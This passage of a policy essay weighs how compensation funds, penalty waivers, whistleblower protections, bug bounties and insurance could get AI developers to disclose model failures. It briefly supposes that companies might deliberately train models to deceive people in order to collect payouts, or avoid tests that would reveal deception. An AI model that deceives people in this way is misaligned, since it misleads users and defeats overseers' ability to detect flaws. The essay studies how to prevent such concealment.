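A fund financed by AI companies would be easier to defend than one financed by taxpayers. New York's law already makes large developers share the cost of running the state's new AI office, though not of any compensation. A similar levy could build a reserve before the first claim, so that nobody would have to raise $300 million afterwards.

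The levy would slightly weaken the incentive to disclose, because a company would fund part of its own payment. If five companies of equal size each paid a fifth of every claim, a company that received $300 million would contribute $60 million of it. To leave the company $300 million better off, the payment would have to be $375 million, with each of its four rivals contributing $75 million. The rivals would no doubt object, although they might also gain its customers and learn about a flaw in their own models.

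Public money may be hard to obtain in the United States. Claims Journal reports that the Trump administration has so far declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation because it fears harming the country's ability to compete with China. A scheme might therefore have to begin in one state, where officials could worry about the budget and about driving away a large employer.

Fast payment probably matters less to a large AI company than to a farmer who owes money for feed. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a year's delay would raise the payment a company needs from $300 million to $330 million. But if the company thought it had only a 50 percent chance of being paid, the promised payment would have to double to $600 million, the full cost of disclosure. The company would therefore benefit more from a quick decision on whether its claim qualifies than from quick payment.

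If a three-month withdrawal could bankrupt a small company, its decision to disclose might depend on how soon the first payment arrives. The fund could advance the cost of testing immediately and pay the rest later.

### Who should qualify?

The Californian and New York laws distinguish between frontier developers, which train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. Both groups must report critical safety incidents, but only the large developers can be fined for failing to. Smaller developers probably also have less money to survive a disclosure. This is a good argument for including them in any scheme, since the government has fewer other ways to influence them.

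Thousands of businesses may build their own products on one developer's model. These deployers resemble farmers with healthy animals near an outbreak, because withdrawing the model can shut down their products through no fault of their own. They may also be the first to see the model fail in ordinary use. A deployer who expects to lose its main product has reason to avoid reporting the failure, and paying only the developer would not change that. Paying for deployers to use another model for a few weeks would help, and would cost much less than covering every deployer's lost profit.

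The European Commission has opened a channel for downstream companies to confidentially report suspected violations by a developer. But a deployer that reports one gets no compensation if the authorities then restrict the model.

Contractors often test models for developers, and may depend on those developers for their next contract. California's new whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it is less clear whether they protect outside contractors. The EU code's wording on retaliation is broader, covering anyone who gives the authorities information acquired through work for the company.

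Staff usually know about a failure before the board does, and they can disclose it when the company won't. California forbids retaliation against covered employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the company's reporting duties are legally binding, so employees who report a breach of those duties are protected too. Protection is less clear for employees who disclose a failure that the company has no duty to report, unless the failure shows a specific and substantial danger.

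Protecting employees from dismissal doesn't compensate them for the money they could lose by disclosing a failure. An employee who owns $2 million of company shares would lose $200,000 if disclosure reduced the share price by 10 percent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays qualifying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. A rule with the same threshold would be of little use in California, where the penalty for one violation cannot exceed $1 million. A fixed reward might work better, but a large one could tempt staff to report a problem to the government instead of to a manager who could fix it that day.

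### Conditions on earlier care

An AI scheme could require advance audits like those American poultry farms face after an outbreak. To qualify for full payment, a developer would have to publish its safety procedures, allow outside tests before release and keep records of the results.

Like a farm, a company that failed the audit could receive a smaller payment instead of none. In the example, offering $400 million to a company that passed and $300 million to one that failed would still give both enough reason to disclose.

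Disclosure could also show that a developer had broken its own published safety rules, which is an offence in California and New York. The government could waive penalties for minor breaches revealed by prompt disclosure, while still prosecuting deliberate fraud.

### Penalty waivers and legal protection

The best-known scheme of this kind is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of unsafe events to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator, the FAA, funds the system but doesn't receive the original reports. If a pilot has unintentionally broken a rule and sends a report within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a recent previous violation can also rule it out.

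Two features of the aviation reporting system would suit AI well. It collects near misses, which the AI laws mostly neglect, and the reports go to an agency with no power to punish. Several people may witness the same event, and each has a reason to report it before the FAA learns of it from someone else. If individual AI researchers could get similar protection, a company would find it harder to keep a failure secret.

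A penalty waiver would do much less for the company itself. A pilot who reports a mistake may have little to lose except their licence, but the AI company's $600 million loss in the example comes from repairs, lost customers and lawsuits, none of which a regulator can waive. The waiver would remove one reason to hide a failure, but it wouldn't make disclosure profitable.

Limiting liability could reduce the payment needed. If prompt disclosure protected the company from the $100 million in claims from lawsuits, disclosure would cost $500 million and the payment needed would fall from $300 million to $200 million. But that $100 million would come from people harmed by the model, who would lose their compensation. Protection would be easier to justify for failures disclosed before anyone was hurt, or if it only stopped plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence.

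In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if they chose to follow standards set by government-approved private bodies. This would reward developers for being certified as meeting those standards rather than for disclosing a particular failure, so it would need an additional rule about reporting.

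Legal safe harbours can also protect outsiders. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. This would indirectly encourage companies to disclose flaws, because a company has less to gain by hiding a flaw it expects outsiders to find.

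Bug bounties, which pay people who find security flaws, work in a similar way. If a $50 million programme of bounties and outside testing raised the chance of discovery from 30 to 60 percent, it would have the same effect in the example as a $300 million payment to the developer. However, the company often runs the bounty and may control what the finder can publish. If the flaw is reported only to the company, the company learns about it but faces no greater risk in concealing it.

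### Would insurance bring failures to light?

Trout argues that insurance can make companies more careful even though it covers part of their losses. Insurers can inspect a client, charge more for risky behaviour, refuse to pay after gross negligence and fund safety research. Insurance is better than no insurance only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

The argument is strongest for catastrophes. Suppose a failure has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a company with $20 billion in assets can lose only $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Higher penalties don't help once they exceed what the company can pay, but an insurer that had to cover more of the damage would have reason to demand precautions.

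Trout doesn't expect the market to provide this by itself. He recommends a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably with one specialised mutual insurer that they would own together. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by insuring with its own subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject, though he says it didn't fund the research.

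His proposal is mainly about preventing harm, and its effect on disclosure would depend on the terms of the insurance policy. If the policy covered the $100 million in lawsuits whether or not the company had disclosed the failure, the gap in the example would shrink from $300 million to $230 million. If the insurer refused to pay for failures the company had hidden, the gap would shrink to $200 million. But if the policy covered both the lawsuits and the $400 million penalty in every case, hiding would become cheaper and the gap would grow to $350 million.

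Insurers may also prefer that developers keep failures quiet, because publicity brings claims. Trout cites work by Abraham and Schwarcz that describes insurers encouraging clients to avoid liability by hiding information. An insurer that learns about a flaw might insist on a repair but still advise the developer not to tell the public. If the insurer is a mutual, the developer would also be disclosing its failures to an organisation partly owned by its rivals. Legally requiring insurers to report serious failures to the government would address the first problem, but might make developers less open with their insurers.

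### Paying rich companies for their own mistakes

An AI developer is harder to sympathize with than a farmer. The wind can carry a virus onto a careful farm, but a developer chose how to train its model and when to sell it. It may also have earned large profits from the model before finding the flaw. Many people would object to giving such a company $300 million, and they would have a good case even if the payment led the company to disclose the flaw.

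The government could reply that it is buying information that might prevent a much larger loss. The reply is weak if the government could get the same information for less public money by raising penalties or improving inspection. It is more convincing when the payment goes to small developers or to companies that found the flaw through unusually thorough testing, or when it covers the direct cost of outside tests.

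Another objection is that companies might create failures to collect the money. Training a model to deceive people could be much cheaper than waiting for a real failure. But a company gains by doing this only if the payment exceeds what disclosure costs it. If the payment were $300 million and the company really lost $600 million, a manufactured failure would leave it $300 million worse off. Companies could still profit from inflated valuations or from models that earn almost nothing, so a scheme should exclude experimental models and never pay more than the verified loss. Training records could help investigators identify deliberate sabotage, but deliberate carelessness would be much harder to prove.

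The effect on ordinary care is less obvious. If extra precautions costing $50 million would reduce the chance of a failure from 40 to 25 percent, they are worth 15 percent of what a failure would cost the company. In the table, a company pays the penalty only if it knew about the failure and hid it. The last column shows how much more the company can expect to lose from a failure if it tested the model and found the flaw than if it never tested it.

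| Policy | Cost of a known failure to the company | Value of precautions costing $50 million | Extra cost of having looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change; the company hides | $300 million | $45 million | $120 million |
| Payment of $300 million | $300 million | $45 million | $120 million |
| 60 percent chance of discovery | $600 million | $90 million | $240 million |
| Penalty of $1,400 million | $600 million | $90 million | $420 million |

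A payment just large enough to get a company to disclose its failures leaves the company as careful as it was when it hid them. Better detection and higher penalties lead to both disclosure and more care, because they make precautions worth buying.

However, penalties for hiding a flaw also make ignorance more attractive. A company that never tests for deception has no known flaw to hide, so under these assumptions it faces no penalty. With a penalty of $1,400 million, finding the flaw costs the company $420 million more than remaining unaware of it. An AI developer can avoid finding a flaw by choosing which tests to run, whereas farmers can't easily avoid noticing dead pigs. Real companies also test models because a flaw is cheaper to repair before release, so the table overstates the temptation.

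A government that heavily penalizes AI developers for hiding failures would also need to require them to look for failures. California lets developers write their own safety frameworks, as long as they cover a list of required topics. A government relying on penalties would have to go further and specify some of the tests itself, or send its own evaluators to run them.
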